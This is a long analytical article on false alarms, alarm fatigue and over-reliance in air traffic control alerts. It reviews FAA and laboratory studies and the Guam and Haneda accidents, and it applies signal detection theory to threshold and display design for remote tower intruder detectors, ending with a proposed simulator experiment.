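Annoyance can also lead people to disable an alert. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an FAA study (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), mentions a facility where accident investigators found that someone had muffled the loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. Some air navigation service providers have switched off their safety systems completely because of nuisance alerts, according to the controllers' federation IFATCA (2024).

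### What controllers did with radar alerts

The FAA study followed a series of accidents. In 2006, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 11 accidents that involved two kinds of radar-based alert. A conflict alert warns that two aircraft are about to come too close, and a minimum safe altitude warning indicates that an aircraft is or soon will be too low. AIN's *NTSB Has 'Serious Concern' With ATC Alerts* (2006) reports that in several of the accidents the software gave a timely warning but controllers did not issue an appropriate safety alert. In one of these, in October 2004, a Learjet crashed into mountains, killing all five people on board.

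Allendoerfer and his co-workers studied ordinary operations, because a list of accidents leaves out the alerts that controllers handled well and so can't show how often they neglect true ones. They matched 785 alerts with voice recordings from American control facilities and noted whether controllers said anything to a pilot or colleague to address the situation. In the table, "terminal" means control of the airspace around airports, and "en route" means control of the airspace between them.

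| | Conflict alerts, en route | Conflict alerts, terminal | Low-altitude warnings, en route | Low-altitude warnings, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts examined | 231 | 376 | 46 | 132 |
| No response | 62% | 44% | 91% | 61% |
| Estimated share without useful information | 87% | 81% | 97% | 87% |

The bottom row seems to combine alerts that received no response with alerts that sounded after controllers had already responded. For en route conflicts, controllers responded to 38% of alerts, and 67% of the aircraft that received a response got it before the alert, so the estimate is 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.67, or 87%. The estimate therefore mixes alerts that needed no action with alerts about dangers that controllers already knew of. The same researchers later published lower figures in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), where the percentages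 of "unnecessary" alerts match those in the "no response" row.

These figures show that most alerts were unhelpful, but not that controllers neglected them. Controllers were often right not to radio the aircraft, since just over half of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts had a special status, such as military aircraft flying close together on purpose. Controllers who checked an alert and decided to wait were also counted as not responding, as were those who never looked. When a controller's first response to a conflict came after the alert and was a control instruction, the median delay was 88 seconds. Alarm fatigue could explain the delay, but the researchers think controllers were more likely waiting to see how the situation developed.

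No officially recorded separation error followed any of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample. This is reassuring but can't rule out rare failures, and a single one could cause an accident. The true error rate could still be as high as about one in 500 alerts.

### A search for the "cry wolf" effect

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested this more directly. They took nearly 500 conflict alerts from five American en route centres and used radar tracks to judge whether each was true, meaning that the aircraft would have come too close if neither had changed course. They counted a change in either aircraft's path as a response by the controller. If false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones, controllers at centres with more false alerts should respond to fewer true alerts, or respond to them later.

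Slightly under half of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between centres. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres where a larger share were false, and the correlation across the five centres was very strong (0.94). But this was mainly because false alerts often need no response. Controllers left 18% of false alerts unanswered and only 1.5% of true ones. Even if those two rates were the same at every centre, 6% of all alerts would go unanswered at a centre where 28% are false and 11% at one where 58% are.

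The researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts responded more slowly or had more losses of separation. Controllers must have begun to act before about 45% of alerts, because the aircraft changed course too soon for an instruction prompted by the alert to have taken effect. When controllers reacted to the alert itself, they responded about 14 seconds faster to true alerts than to false ones. The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), concludes that the alert algorithms need no substantial change.

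The finding that controllers answered almost all true alerts is much stronger than the finding that false alerts made no difference. The researchers argue that their sample was large enough to make the absence of an effect meaningful, but only three or four true alerts (1.5%) went unanswered. That is far too few to tell whether unanswered true alerts are more common at centres with many false ones.

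Wickens and colleagues may also have counted too many alerts as answered. They found no response to about 10% of conflict alerts, while Allendoerfer and colleagues, whose en route sample came from the same five centres, found no response to 62%. The main reason is probably that they defined a response differently. If an aircraft was due to turn anyway, its radar track would show a change of course just after the alert. Wickens and colleagues would count that alert as true and answered, even if the controller never noticed it, while Allendoerfer and colleagues would count it as unanswered because nobody said anything.

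The studies also differ on how often errors occurred. In the radar tracks, aircraft came closer than the normal minimum after roughly 10% of alerts, whereas the official database listed no errors. Some of these pairs may have been allowed to fly closer, for example because one pilot had the other aircraft in sight, and some errors may be missing from the database.

### Why many false alerts need not bring neglect

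Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false conflict alerts did little harm because they were plausible. Most involved aircraft on course to pass only slightly farther apart than the minimum. A controller who looks at such an alert finds two aircraft worth watching and can see why the software reacted. In a remote tower, a false alert for a van that brakes hard just before the runway would be similarly understandable, whereas one for a swaying bush would show the controller only that the software confuses bushes with vehicles.

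The controllers could also check each alert quickly, since the display already showed both aircraft with their heights and speeds. But according to the journal version, they complied less with the alert system when the conflict was difficult to visualise. This could also be a problem in remote towers, where a person at the far end of the runway may be only a couple of pixels tall on the panorama. If the controller has to steer the zoom camera to find out whether an alert is true, each false alert takes more time and the controller is more tempted to skip the check.

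Also, about half of the conflict alerts were true, so controllers had good reason to attend to them. At the invented airport with a false alert every hour, only 0.07% of alerts are true, and results from these centres can't show what controllers would do there. Shares below 1% do occur in practice. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts generated over 11 months by a system in West African upper airspace, and classed 313 as false. One cause was that the system incorrectly combined position data from different sensors.

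That leaves two true alerts in 11 months, which is too few to measure how well controllers respond to them. The West African study suggests that controllers might also come to disregard other warnings if they use the same sound as frequent false conflict alerts. A remote tower that uses one chime for both birds and vehicles on the runway would run the same risk, because birds are likely to set it off far more often.

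The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging than the evidence from the American centres. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of alarms in operating theatres, although this figure, like the radar figures, includes alarms that needed no response. They also cite interviews with hospital staff who no longer responded to every alarm and sometimes missed critical ones.

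### Are false alarms worse than misses?

In the laboratory, researchers can control how often an aid gives false alerts and how often it misses events. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place on the upper part of a screen. They also watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge below it and pressed a key when its value left a safe range. This happened in half of the 80 trials. A green or red flash after each trial showed whether they had been right.

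One group had no aid, and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. For the other two groups, the alarm was right in 60% of trials. In one of these groups, it sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 trials with no failure. In the other, it never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in these two groups which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Share of true alarms | True alarms answered | Average time to answer | Detection score (d′) |
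|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 |
| Always right | 100% | 96% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 56% | 93% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 100% | 100% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The score d′, from signal detection theory, measures how well people tell failures from normal readings. It is 0 for guessing and rises with accuracy. Students whose alarm gave many false alarms scored significantly lower than those whose alarm missed many failures, and lower than those with no alarm. They also took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with an alarm that was always right, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

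The students still answered 93% of true alarms, compared with 96% for the perfect alarm, so false alarms mainly slowed responses and rarely led students to ignore a true alarm. The delay was 1.3 seconds, in which an aircraft landing at 120 knots covers about 80 metres. A delay that short would seldom change the outcome on a runway, but a controller who has to turn a zoom camera would need much longer to check an alert than a student glancing at a gauge.

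More surprisingly, the students whose alarm gave many false warnings steered worse than those with the perfect alarm even in trials when their alarm stayed silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. False alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance. Dixon and his co-authors offer several possible reasons, including that false alarms are so noticeable that people stop trusting the aid in general.

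Remote tower controllers who distrust a detector may keep scanning the unmarked parts of the runway, which would counteract over-reliance. But the students did worse than the unaided group at both tasks, despite their extra checks.

Not everyone accepts that one kind of error spills over in this way. Earlier work by Joachim Meyer implied that false alarms should affect only compliance and misses only reliance. A sensible user would behave this way, because the number of false alarms has no bearing on whether silence is trustworthy. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler ran a separate experiment on whether the two responses are independent. Eye tracking provides some support for the spillover. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared similar aids in simulated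 drone flights. According to a summary by Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew people's eyes towards the instruments that the alarm was already monitoring, but low statistical power ruled out strong claims.

The claim that false alarms do more harm than misses is harder to apply to a runway. The alarm with many misses caught only eight failures in 40, so the students had to detect most failures themselves and the alarm seldom disrupted them. Each failure they overlooked affected only one trial. On a runway, overlooking one vehicle can kill hundreds of people, while a false alert usually wastes a few seconds. The experiment also can't show how people respond when failures are years apart, since the students encountered one about every minute.

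A rule of thumb from the same line of research, that people do better without an aid whose reliability is below 70%, has similar limits. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a review by Wickens and Dixon that found this threshold. They conclude that air traffic alerts, more than 80% of which they judged unhelpful, would have to improve dramatically before anyone could say that they significantly help controllers. But the 80% includes alerts about dangers that controllers had already spotted, which don't show that the software is unreliable. When dangers are rare, the share of true alerts can also be tiny even if the software is right almost all the time. Applying the rule to that share would mean rejecting nearly every warning system for rare disasters, including most smoke detectors.

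### Guam, 1997

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching Guam at night flew into a hill about three miles short of the runway, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. In its final report in 2000, the NTSB attributed the accident mainly to how the crew flew and monitored the approach. It also found that the FAA had contributed by intentionally inhibiting the minimum safe altitude warning at Guam, so the controller received no alert that the aircraft was too low.

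The FAA had inhibited the warning because of nuisance alerts. Needless alerts therefore played a part in the accident, but this wasn't alarm fatigue, since no controller ignored an alert or responded late to one. With the warning inhibited, controllers had no alert to respond to. The nearest equivalent in a remote tower would be a mask that someone draws over part of the runway to stop false detections and then leaves in place. The controllers on duty might never learn which detections it was suppressing.

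### Haneda, 2024

The Haneda accident is closer to the remote tower problem because it involved an alert for an intruder on a runway. On 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 struck a Japan Coast Guard aircraft from behind as it touched down. The Coast Guard aircraft had entered the runway without permission and had been standing there for about 40 seconds. According to Airways, five of the Coast Guard crew died and their captain survived, while all 379 people on the A350 escaped.

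Haneda had a system that compared the positions of aircraft on the ground with those of arriving ones. If an aircraft crossed the holding point while another was about to land, the system turned the runway yellow on the controllers' monitors and changed the aircraft's label, but made no sound. FlightGlobal reports the Japan Transport Safety Board's finding that the system worked normally on the evening of the collision. The warning began seven seconds after the Coast Guard aircraft crossed the holding point and lasted 68 seconds, until the collision. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that controllers, pilots and aircraft together need at least 20 seconds to respond to an alert, so 68 seconds should have been enough to send the A350 around.

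The investigators found a history of nuisance warnings. The system's calculations included safety margins, so it could give a warning when two aircraft weren't going to occupy the runway at the same time, or when they were but the situation was routine. Controllers in the airport's east tower regarded the system as "difficult to rely on" and "did not normally expect to take any action" when it gave a warning. The airport had no rules on how to respond to a warning and no material explaining to controllers how the system worked.

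This supports part of a diagnosis of alarm fatigue. By their own account, controllers had low compliance because needless warnings had taught them that a warning usually required no action. It doesn't establish that this habit caused them not to respond that night. According to Airways, the controllers neither noticed the warning nor responded to it, and someone looking out of the window can easily miss a silent change of colour on one monitor, even if the system has been reliable. Nuisance warnings may have made controllers look at the monitor less often, but the published findings don't show how often they looked or whether they would have looked more often if the system had been better. The missing sound, the missing procedure and the distrust could each have been enough to prevent a response.

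Japan has since strengthened the runway alerts for controllers at eight major airports, including Haneda, according to a Japanese paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Controllers are less likely to miss a more conspicuous alert, but making it conspicuous doesn't reduce the needless warnings. Allendoerfer and colleagues argued in 2007 that if controllers already distrust an alert, making it louder will only irritate them and reduce their trust further.

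## Where should the threshold be set, and how should detections be shown?

An airport can reduce needless alerts by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more intruders. Signal detection theory, which researchers used to score the controllers at Erfurt, also gives a formula for the best threshold. The formula assumes that the software acts alone, which isn't true in a tower.

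### The best threshold for the software alone

Suppose the software inspects the runway every ten seconds and scores the strength of the evidence for an intruder. Rain, shadows and image noise make the score vary even when the runway is empty. Over many inspections, the scores from an empty runway form a bell curve, and the scores from a runway with an intruder form a second bell curve higher up the scale. Because the curves overlap, some intruders will score below any given threshold or some empty runways will score above it, and usually both.

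The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Better cameras or training data can increase d′. Moving the threshold does not change d′ and only trades misses for false detections.

At each point on the scale, the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that number is with an intruder than without one. The software does best on average if it marks an intruder whenever this ratio exceeds:

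β = [P(no event) / P(event)] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false detection) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

Rare events push the threshold up and expensive misses push it down. Take a detector with a d′ of 3 and an intruder in one of every 1,000 inspections. If correct decisions have no value of their own and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false detection, then:

β = (0.999 / 0.001) × (1 / 1,000) = 0.999, or about 1

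To find the threshold itself, put the peak for an empty runway at 0 and the peak for an intruder at d′, and give both curves a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio at point x is then exp(d′x − d′²/2), and it equals β at:

x = d′/2 + ln(β) / d′

When β is 1, its logarithm is zero and the threshold is 1.5, halfway between the peaks. Under the normal distribution, the hit rate is then 93%, and 6.7% of inspections of an empty runway produce a false detection. If a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false detection, β is about 10 and the threshold is 1.5 + 2.30/3, or 2.27. The hit rate falls to 77% and the rate of false detections to 1.2%.

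Runway intruders are much rarer than one in 1,000 inspections. If an airport had four intrusions in 5,000 opening hours, and each lasted for a single inspection, there would be one intruder in every 450,000 inspections. If the airport treated a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alert, β would be 450. The software would then find only 30% of the intruders and give about one false alert a day. To get back to a hit rate of 93%, the airport would have to treat a miss as 450,000 times as bad as a false alert, and it would get 24 false alerts an hour.

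A ratio that high is plausible. To use invented figures, if a controller costs 72 dollars an hour, a five-second check costs ten cents. If one missed intruder in 1,000 led to a collision costing 500 million dollars, the average miss would cost 500,000 dollars, or five million times as much as the check. The formula would justify even more than 24 false alerts an hour, but it leaves out how each false alert makes controllers respond less carefully to the next.

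### What changes when a controller has to respond

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed systems in which an automatic monitor alerts a person, who then checks the data and decides. They modelled the monitor and the person as noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. The best threshold for the automatic monitor alone was not the best for the pair, because the pair's performance depends heavily on how the person monitors. They concluded that designers could achieve large gains by adjusting the automatic monitor to the operator's workload.

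The example with one intruder in 1,000 inspections shows how this could happen. In it, 1.4% of alerts are true at the lower threshold and 6.2% at the higher one. Suppose controllers respond to 95% of true alerts at the higher threshold. They then catch 73% of intruders through alerts (0.77 × 0.95). The lower threshold is better only if they still respond to at least 78% of true alerts, since 0.93 × 0.78 is also 73%. No remote tower study has measured whether they would.

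Controllers also see some intruders without an alert, but this helps less if haze hides the same objects from both them and the software. If the controller and the software each had a d′ of 2 and their evidence could be pooled perfectly, their combined d′ would be 2.8 with independent errors, but 2.3 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Real controllers would gain less, because a box shows them only that the evidence crossed the threshold, not by how much.

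### The case for a low threshold and the case for a high one

The usual argument for a low threshold is that controllers can check a false alert but have nothing to check when the system misses something. Wickens and Colcombe found some support for this in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Their student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while a small display showed other aircraft, with a new one every ten seconds. About half would come within three miles. For twelve students, the alert had a neutral threshold and made ten misses and ten false alerts in 80 aircraft. For another twelve, it had a lower threshold and made four misses and 16 false alerts.

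The students with the lower threshold distinguished conflicts from harmless traffic much better, with a d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89. Their steering error was also 11% smaller, perhaps because they could ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent. They took about a second longer to respond in some conditions.

The difference in d′ is suspiciously large. The alert's own d′ was only slightly higher in the second experiment (1.54 against 1.33), and Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain the students' improvement. Each setting was tested on a different group of 12 students, so part of the improvement may reflect a difference between the groups. Wickens and Colcombe also acknowledge that some other studies found the benefit to the other task and some didn't. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and his co-authors, frequent false alarms did more harm than frequent misses, but that alarm gave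 32 false warnings in 80 trials, twice as many as Wickens and Colcombe's. A low threshold may therefore help if it is moderate but do harm if it is extreme.

The case for a high threshold rests on compliance. As Wickens and Colcombe summarise Sorkin and Woods's analysis, a person with an automatic monitor may do better than a person alone only if the monitor has a fairly low false alarm rate. Wickens and Colcombe favour a low threshold, but 70% of the alerts in their second experiment were true. They warn against extending the result to rare events, where the share of true alerts can be far below half.

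A low threshold seems the better choice for boxes, because most boxes surround real traffic at any setting and a controller can usually dismiss a bad one at a glance. A higher threshold is easier to defend for alerts about runway intruders, because at 24 false alerts an hour, controllers would be unlikely to respond promptly to the rare true one. The alert function would then miss many intruders, so controllers couldn't treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the runway is clear. One detector can feed both displays with different thresholds, so a vehicle detected with too little confidence for an alert can still have a box.

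### Different thresholds in different places

A missed vehicle on the runway is more dangerous than one on the apron, so the formula sets a lower threshold for the runway. If a miss there is ten times as harmful and everything else is equal, the hit rates differ as in the first example, with 93% on the runway and 77% on the apron. But the runway would also have more than five times as many false detections per inspection as the apron, and false detections on the runway are the most likely to make a controller hold a departure or send an aircraft around. Jakobi and Meixner's advice to accept more unwanted boxes is easiest to follow over the sea or the grass, where the extra hits are least useful.

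Unwanted boxes increased in all areas at once in the DLR simulation, so it doesn't show where on the airfield thresholds should differ, or whether controllers would have accepted many flickering boxes in the traffic pattern if the runway had stayed free of them. Different thresholds could also confuse controllers. Someone who has learned on the apron that faint objects get no box may wrongly expect the same on the runway. The reverse mistake is worse, because a controller used to seeing faint objects boxed on the runway may take a missing box on the apron to mean that nothing is there.

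Masking a public road behind the fence can delay the appearance of a box around a van that turns off the road into the airfield. The software could avoid this delay by tracking objects on the road without displaying boxes around them, so that it is already tracking any that cross the fence. This takes more computing time, and a mask with a misplaced boundary could still hide a vehicle just inside the fence.

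### Boxes for traffic, alerts for conflicts

Three of the seven controllers in the DLR simulation never noticed the overflying aircraft, perhaps because its box looked like all the others. An alert would make it stand out, but the software would need a rule for deciding when something is wrong.

One such rule compares detections with clearances. If the electronic flight strips show that nobody has permission to enter the runway, any object crossing the holding point should set off an alert. If a snowplough has permission, the software can suppress the alert, which removes many of the alerts that need no action. The rule depends on the strips being up to date. A controller who gives a clearance by radio and enters it ten seconds later will get a false alert, and one who forgets to cancel the snowplough's permission will get no alert when it drives back onto the runway. Rules also cover only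 the situations their designers thought of, so boxes remain useful for the rest.

A milder option is to give a different colour to any object that has no matching flight plan, transponder signal or vehicle permission. The overflying aircraft at Braunschweig would have stood out among the regular traffic without setting off an alarm. In *Please have a Look here*, Ohneiser, Gürlük and colleagues report that most of the five radar controllers in a trial of a different aid wanted a visual cue for targets without a flight plan. But at a small airport, many light aircraft and mowers might lack a match, and controllers would soon get used to the colour. A swapped track, like the one in the Houston video, would be worse, because an intruder could be shown with the colour and call sign of an aircraft that has permission to be there.

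### Adding a second sensor

If d′ is too low, no threshold will give an airport both few misses and few false alerts. With a d′ of 3 and the runway inspected every ten seconds, a hit rate of 93% came with 24 false alerts an hour. How much a second sensor raises d′ depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

| Sensors | Combined d′ | False alerts per hour at a hit rate of 93% |
|---|---|---|
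| One camera | 3.0 | 24 |
| Two cameras, errors correlated at 0.5 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Camera and radar, independent errors | 4.2 | 1.1 |

The table assumes that each sensor has a d′ of 3 and that the software combines them perfectly. Even then, the best pair gives a false alert about once an hour, which is a lot for an event that happens four times a year. Reducing this to one a day would take a d′ of about 5. Combining sensors badly can add false alerts, as in the West African airspace system, where mistakes in merging position data caused false conflict alerts.

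Transponder data also helps by explaining harmless detections. But if an airport adds this data and then reports a single hit rate for all traffic, that rate may hide a continuing problem with detecting deer, pedestrians and vehicles without transponders.

### Showing how sure the detector is

A designer can use several thresholds and show how confident the software is in each detection, for example with a thin outline for a doubtful object and a solid box for a clear one. With both thresholds from the first example, 6.2% of the boxes would mark real intruders, compared with only 0.3% of the outlines. The outlines would still account for 18% of the intruders that the software found. A controller who ignored the outlines would lose those detections, but would at least not learn from their false alarms to ignore the boxes too.

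In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms with people who had to steer while judging whether a row of four numbers indicated a signal. They concluded that graded alarms can improve how people divide their attention without adding to their attentional load, but the experiment had only four participants. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the alarms improved monitoring when steering was hard, but didn't improve the steering itself. They also cite work by St. John and Manes, in which graded information made a visual search more accurate. Visual search is closer to what a tower controller does, but the participants in that study had no other task.

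Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from graded alerts in their own experiments. Their graded alert added a middle level, an amber border or the spoken words "traffic traffic", for aircraft due to pass at three or four miles. In the first experiment, students' steering error was 7% higher with the graded alert than with the plain one, and they were no better at finding conflicts. In the second, the graded alert made them less accurate when steering was hard. The middle level marked near misses and narrow conflicts, so it showed how close an aircraft would come more than how reliable the alert was. The experiments may therefore be a poor test of confidence displays.

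Later laboratory experiments have been more favourable to graded alarms, although a plain alarm with a high threshold has sometimes done just as well. None used a remote tower detector, and there seems to be no published test of whether controllers find more intruders when they can see the detector's confidence.

Such a display would first need scores that reflect how often the software is right. A neural network's score of 0.65 doesn't mean a 65% chance of being right. In the Houston test, with the minimum score set at 0.5, 87% of boxes held an aircraft in clear images, but 15% did under heavy blur. Raw scores would therefore be most misleading in conditions where controllers can't easily check them. Scores also appear only where the software has found something, so they don't help controllers judge whether it has missed an aircraft.

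### Removing boxes and switching them off

Removing the box from any object that has stood still for a set time keeps parked aircraft unmarked, but the time limit has to suit each place. At Haneda, the Coast Guard aircraft stood on the runway for about 40 seconds, so a video detector with a 30-second limit would have removed its box about ten seconds before the collision. A detector with a short limit on the parking stands and no limit on the runway would have kept the box. Choosing a limit is harder for the positions where aircraft wait to enter the runway, because aircraft often stand there for minutes and controllers most need to see them when they start to move.

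Manual switching raises a similar problem. EASA wants controllers to be able to turn overlays off, which is useful when, for example, a box covers an aircraft's landing gear. But a controller might switch the boxes off and hand over to a colleague, who then assumes the airfield is empty because no boxes are showing. A sign that stays on screen while the boxes are off would help. So would a switch that hides the boxes but keeps the alerts, because a controller who is tired of clutter may still want warnings. Ohneiser and colleagues' trial doesn't show how controllers would use a switch. Their aid had one, but they didn't tell the controllers about it because they wanted to see the aid in use.

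A controller also needs to know when the detector is on but working badly. Rain cut the hit rate in the Houston images from 98% to 61%, and on the screen this would have looked like less traffic. Software could estimate how well the detector is working by checking whether it draws boxes around aircraft already identified by their transponders. A warning could appear whenever at least three of the last ten such aircraft had no box. If the Houston rates applied to whole aircraft, and one miss didn't make the next more likely, the warning would appear in less than 0.1% of checks in clear weather and in 82% of checks in that rain.

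Ten aircraft may take several hours to arrive at a small airport, and by then the rain may have stopped. Aircraft are easier to detect than people or animals, so the warning could stay off while the detector misses every pedestrian. Measuring image contrast directly would give a faster response, but it wouldn't reveal a software fault. If the warning stays on for most of the winter, controllers will probably stop noticing it.

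### Cues that depend on where the controller is looking

Boxes and alerts look the same whether or not the controller has already seen the object. DLR has developed an aid for radar controllers that adapts its cues to what they have looked at. An eye tracker below the screen records which aircraft the controller looks at, and the software compares this with a list of events that need attention. If the controller hasn't looked at an aircraft involved in one of these events, a frame appears around its label. After a while, the software adds a pale spotlight and then a glowing ring. The cue disappears as soon as the controller looks at the aircraft or moves the mouse over it, and returns if the event remains unresolved.

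Ohneiser and colleagues tested it in Budapest in January 2019 with five Hungarian en route controllers, who each worked for about an hour with the cues and an hour without. The software displayed cues for 114 events: 95 handovers of aircraft to or from another controller and 19 conflicts. Controllers noticed 75 at the first level, 30 at the second and 9 at the third. They took 8.3 seconds on average to look at the right place, or 3.1 seconds for conflicts.

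The researchers recorded no comparable times for the run without the cues, so those times don't show that the cues helped. Controllers' acceptance ratings rose from 2.8 to 7.4 out of 10. Their average workload rating was 3.4 in both runs on one scale, but lower with the cues on another (4.0 against 5.2). With only five people, the researchers did no significance tests. One controller complained that the system sometimes drew attention away from a problem that needed it.

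The system also counts anything the controller looks at as noticed. The eye tracker's range covers a few centimetres of screen, so it can count several aircraft as seen at once. One controller zoomed out to a map of Europe to test whether a single look at the middle would count for every aircraft on it. On a tower panorama, where a distant person is two pixels tall, a look in the right direction is even weaker evidence that the controller has seen anything.

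Rataj, Ohneiser and colleagues, in *Attention*, describe the same trial and add a survey of 85 Romanian controllers, 59 from en route control and 26 from approach control. When asked what helps them most with a task, 75 chose values in the aircraft label and 53 chose highlighting in the label. Most said they scan the radar screen clockwise. The researchers conclude that cues should be visual and as unobtrusive as possible, and shouldn't interrupt a scan that would soon reach the event anyway. None of the controllers surveyed worked in a tower, and a runway check follows a different order from a radar scan.

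Controllers may miss unobtrusive cues, as the silent colour change at Haneda suggests. Ohneiser and colleagues cite a study of large displays in which movement worked better than colour for notifications. A cue that starts faint and grows stronger if the controller doesn't look is a reasonable compromise, provided it strengthens quickly enough. An aircraft on final approach covers 500 metres in the 8.3 seconds that controllers needed on average in Budapest.

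In a remote tower, this method would share the detector's blind spots if it highlighted only detected objects, but it could highlight places instead. If a controller was about to clear a landing and hadn't looked at the far third of the runway, the software could highlight that stretch even if it had detected nothing there. This would counter over-reliance. An earlier European project, MINIMA, did something similar by highlighting aircraft that controllers had neglected, and most of the Budapest controllers wanted that function. They were less keen on cues for neglected airspace, but radar controllers have little reason to examine airspace without aircraft labels, whereas tower controllers have to check a runway even when it looks empty.

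### Sound and vibration

A sound can reach a controller who is looking down at the flight strips. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, students detected conflicts better with a spoken alert than with a red border around the display (d′ of 2.14 against 1.37). With a lower threshold, which produced more false alerts, this advantage almost vanished, and steering was slightly worse with the spoken alert. Frequent false alerts are therefore a bigger problem when they are audible. Rataj and colleagues add that controllers spend much of their time on the radio, so sounds have to compete with pilots' voices and can quickly become annoying.

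Reynal, Arico and colleagues, in *Investigating Multimodal Augmentations Contribution to Remote Control Tower Contexts*, tested sound and vibration in a simulated remote tower. Sixteen French controllers handled traffic at Muret airport in fog so thick that they could see aircraft only on the parking areas. Each worked four sessions, with one airport or two and with or without the aids. When an aircraft moved without permission, a beep came from its direction until the controller turned toward it. For a runway incursion, the seat also vibrated until the controller pressed a button. A vibration in the backrest signalled a radio call from the second airport, and engine sounds became louder when the controller faced an aircraft.

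With one airport, controllers took an average of 9.8 seconds to turn towards an unauthorised movement with the aids and 58.1 seconds without them, a significant difference. The paper prints these times without units, but they appear to be in milliseconds and are converted to seconds here. With two airports, the difference was not significant, and the published averages imply about 27 seconds with the aids and 25 without.

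The result for one airport is less impressive than it looks. The beep stopped only when controllers turned their heads, which gave them an extra reason to turn quickly. In thick fog, they could have noticed the movement on the ground radar and dealt with it without looking up. Controllers without aids were also more than twice as fast with two airports as with one, which is odd and suggests that the 58-second figure is unusually high for some other reason. The experiment shows that a directional sound can get a controller to turn their head within about ten seconds, but not how much sooner the controller understands what is happening.

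Reynal and colleagues found that the aids had no significant effect on response times to runway incursions or to calls from the second airport, but controllers rated the runway incursion alert as the most useful of the four. Workload ratings were higher with the aids on, and an expert observer rated controllers' performance lower when they had the aids and two airports to handle. The researchers suspect that controllers needed more practice with the unfamiliar signals. Some participants also found the vibration distracting.

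The paper doesn't mention false or missing alerts. A beep that makes a controller turn towards an intruder will also make them turn towards a swaying bush that the system has wrongly flagged, and away from whatever else is happening on the airfield.

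## What study would show over-reliance or alarm fatigue in a remote tower?

Testing for over-reliance and alarm fatigue in remote towers would take a new experiment. Nobody has run the simulator study proposed here, and its numbers are suggestions unless they come from a named source.

### Two hypotheses and five groups

The first hypothesis is that controllers notice an unmarked intruder less often when working with a detector than without one. The second is that they respond less often, or later, to a true alert after many false alerts than after a few. A single score, such as the share of all intruders noticed, could hide both effects. In Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, frequent false alarms seemed to make students check more for themselves, so controllers who get many false alerts could be slow to answer alerts but good at finding unmarked vehicles.

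Each controller would work alone at a simulated single-runway airport for about four hours over two days. In the last run, a van would drive past the holding point and stop on the far third of the runway when a landing aircraft was a minute from touchdown. This event would be identical for every controller, and only the boxes and alerts would differ.

| Group | Boxes on ordinary traffic | Van on the runway | False alerts beforehand |
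|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No box or alert | 0 |
| B | Yes | Box and alert | 2 |
| C | Yes | Box and alert | 24 |
| D | Yes | No box or alert | 2 |
| E | Yes | No box or alert | 24 |

Comparing A with D tests the first hypothesis, because neither group gets help with the van but only D is used to having a detector. Comparing B with C tests the second. Comparing A with B shows how much a working detector helps, and comparing D with E shows whether false alerts keep controllers scanning. Researchers should name the first two as the main comparisons before collecting data, because five groups allow ten comparisons and one could easily look significant by chance.

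The van has to be moderately hard to see. In the DLR simulation, no controller working without boxes noticed the overflying aircraft, so reliance on the boxes could not have lowered the detection rate. A preliminary test would help choose the van's size and distance, but only roughly. If nine of ten controllers noticed the van, the true share among all controllers could be anywhere from 55% to almost 100%.

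At least half of the false alerts should look like real traffic, such as a van that brakes just before the holding point, because the DLR controllers found the large, empty boxes in their simulator easy to dismiss. Controllers should also see the alert work correctly in training. Otherwise, those in group C would have heard 24 alerts, all false, and would have good reason to think the alert was broken.

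### Changing one error rate at a time

The easiest way to produce more false alerts is to lower a detector's threshold, but this also raises its hit rate. If controllers then overlooked more vehicles the detector hadn't marked, researchers couldn't tell whether the false alerts had distracted them or the higher hit rate had made them rely on the detector.

In a simulator, researchers can script every box and alert instead of running a real detector. DLR did this when it held the hit rate at 88% and varied only the unwanted boxes. A follow-up experiment could fix the number of false alerts and set the hit rate for ordinary traffic at either 88% or 100%. At 88%, controllers would sometimes see an aircraft without a box, which may keep them looking for others. Similarly, people in the gauge experiment caught more faults when the software's hit rate kept changing.

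### A long reliable period before the first miss

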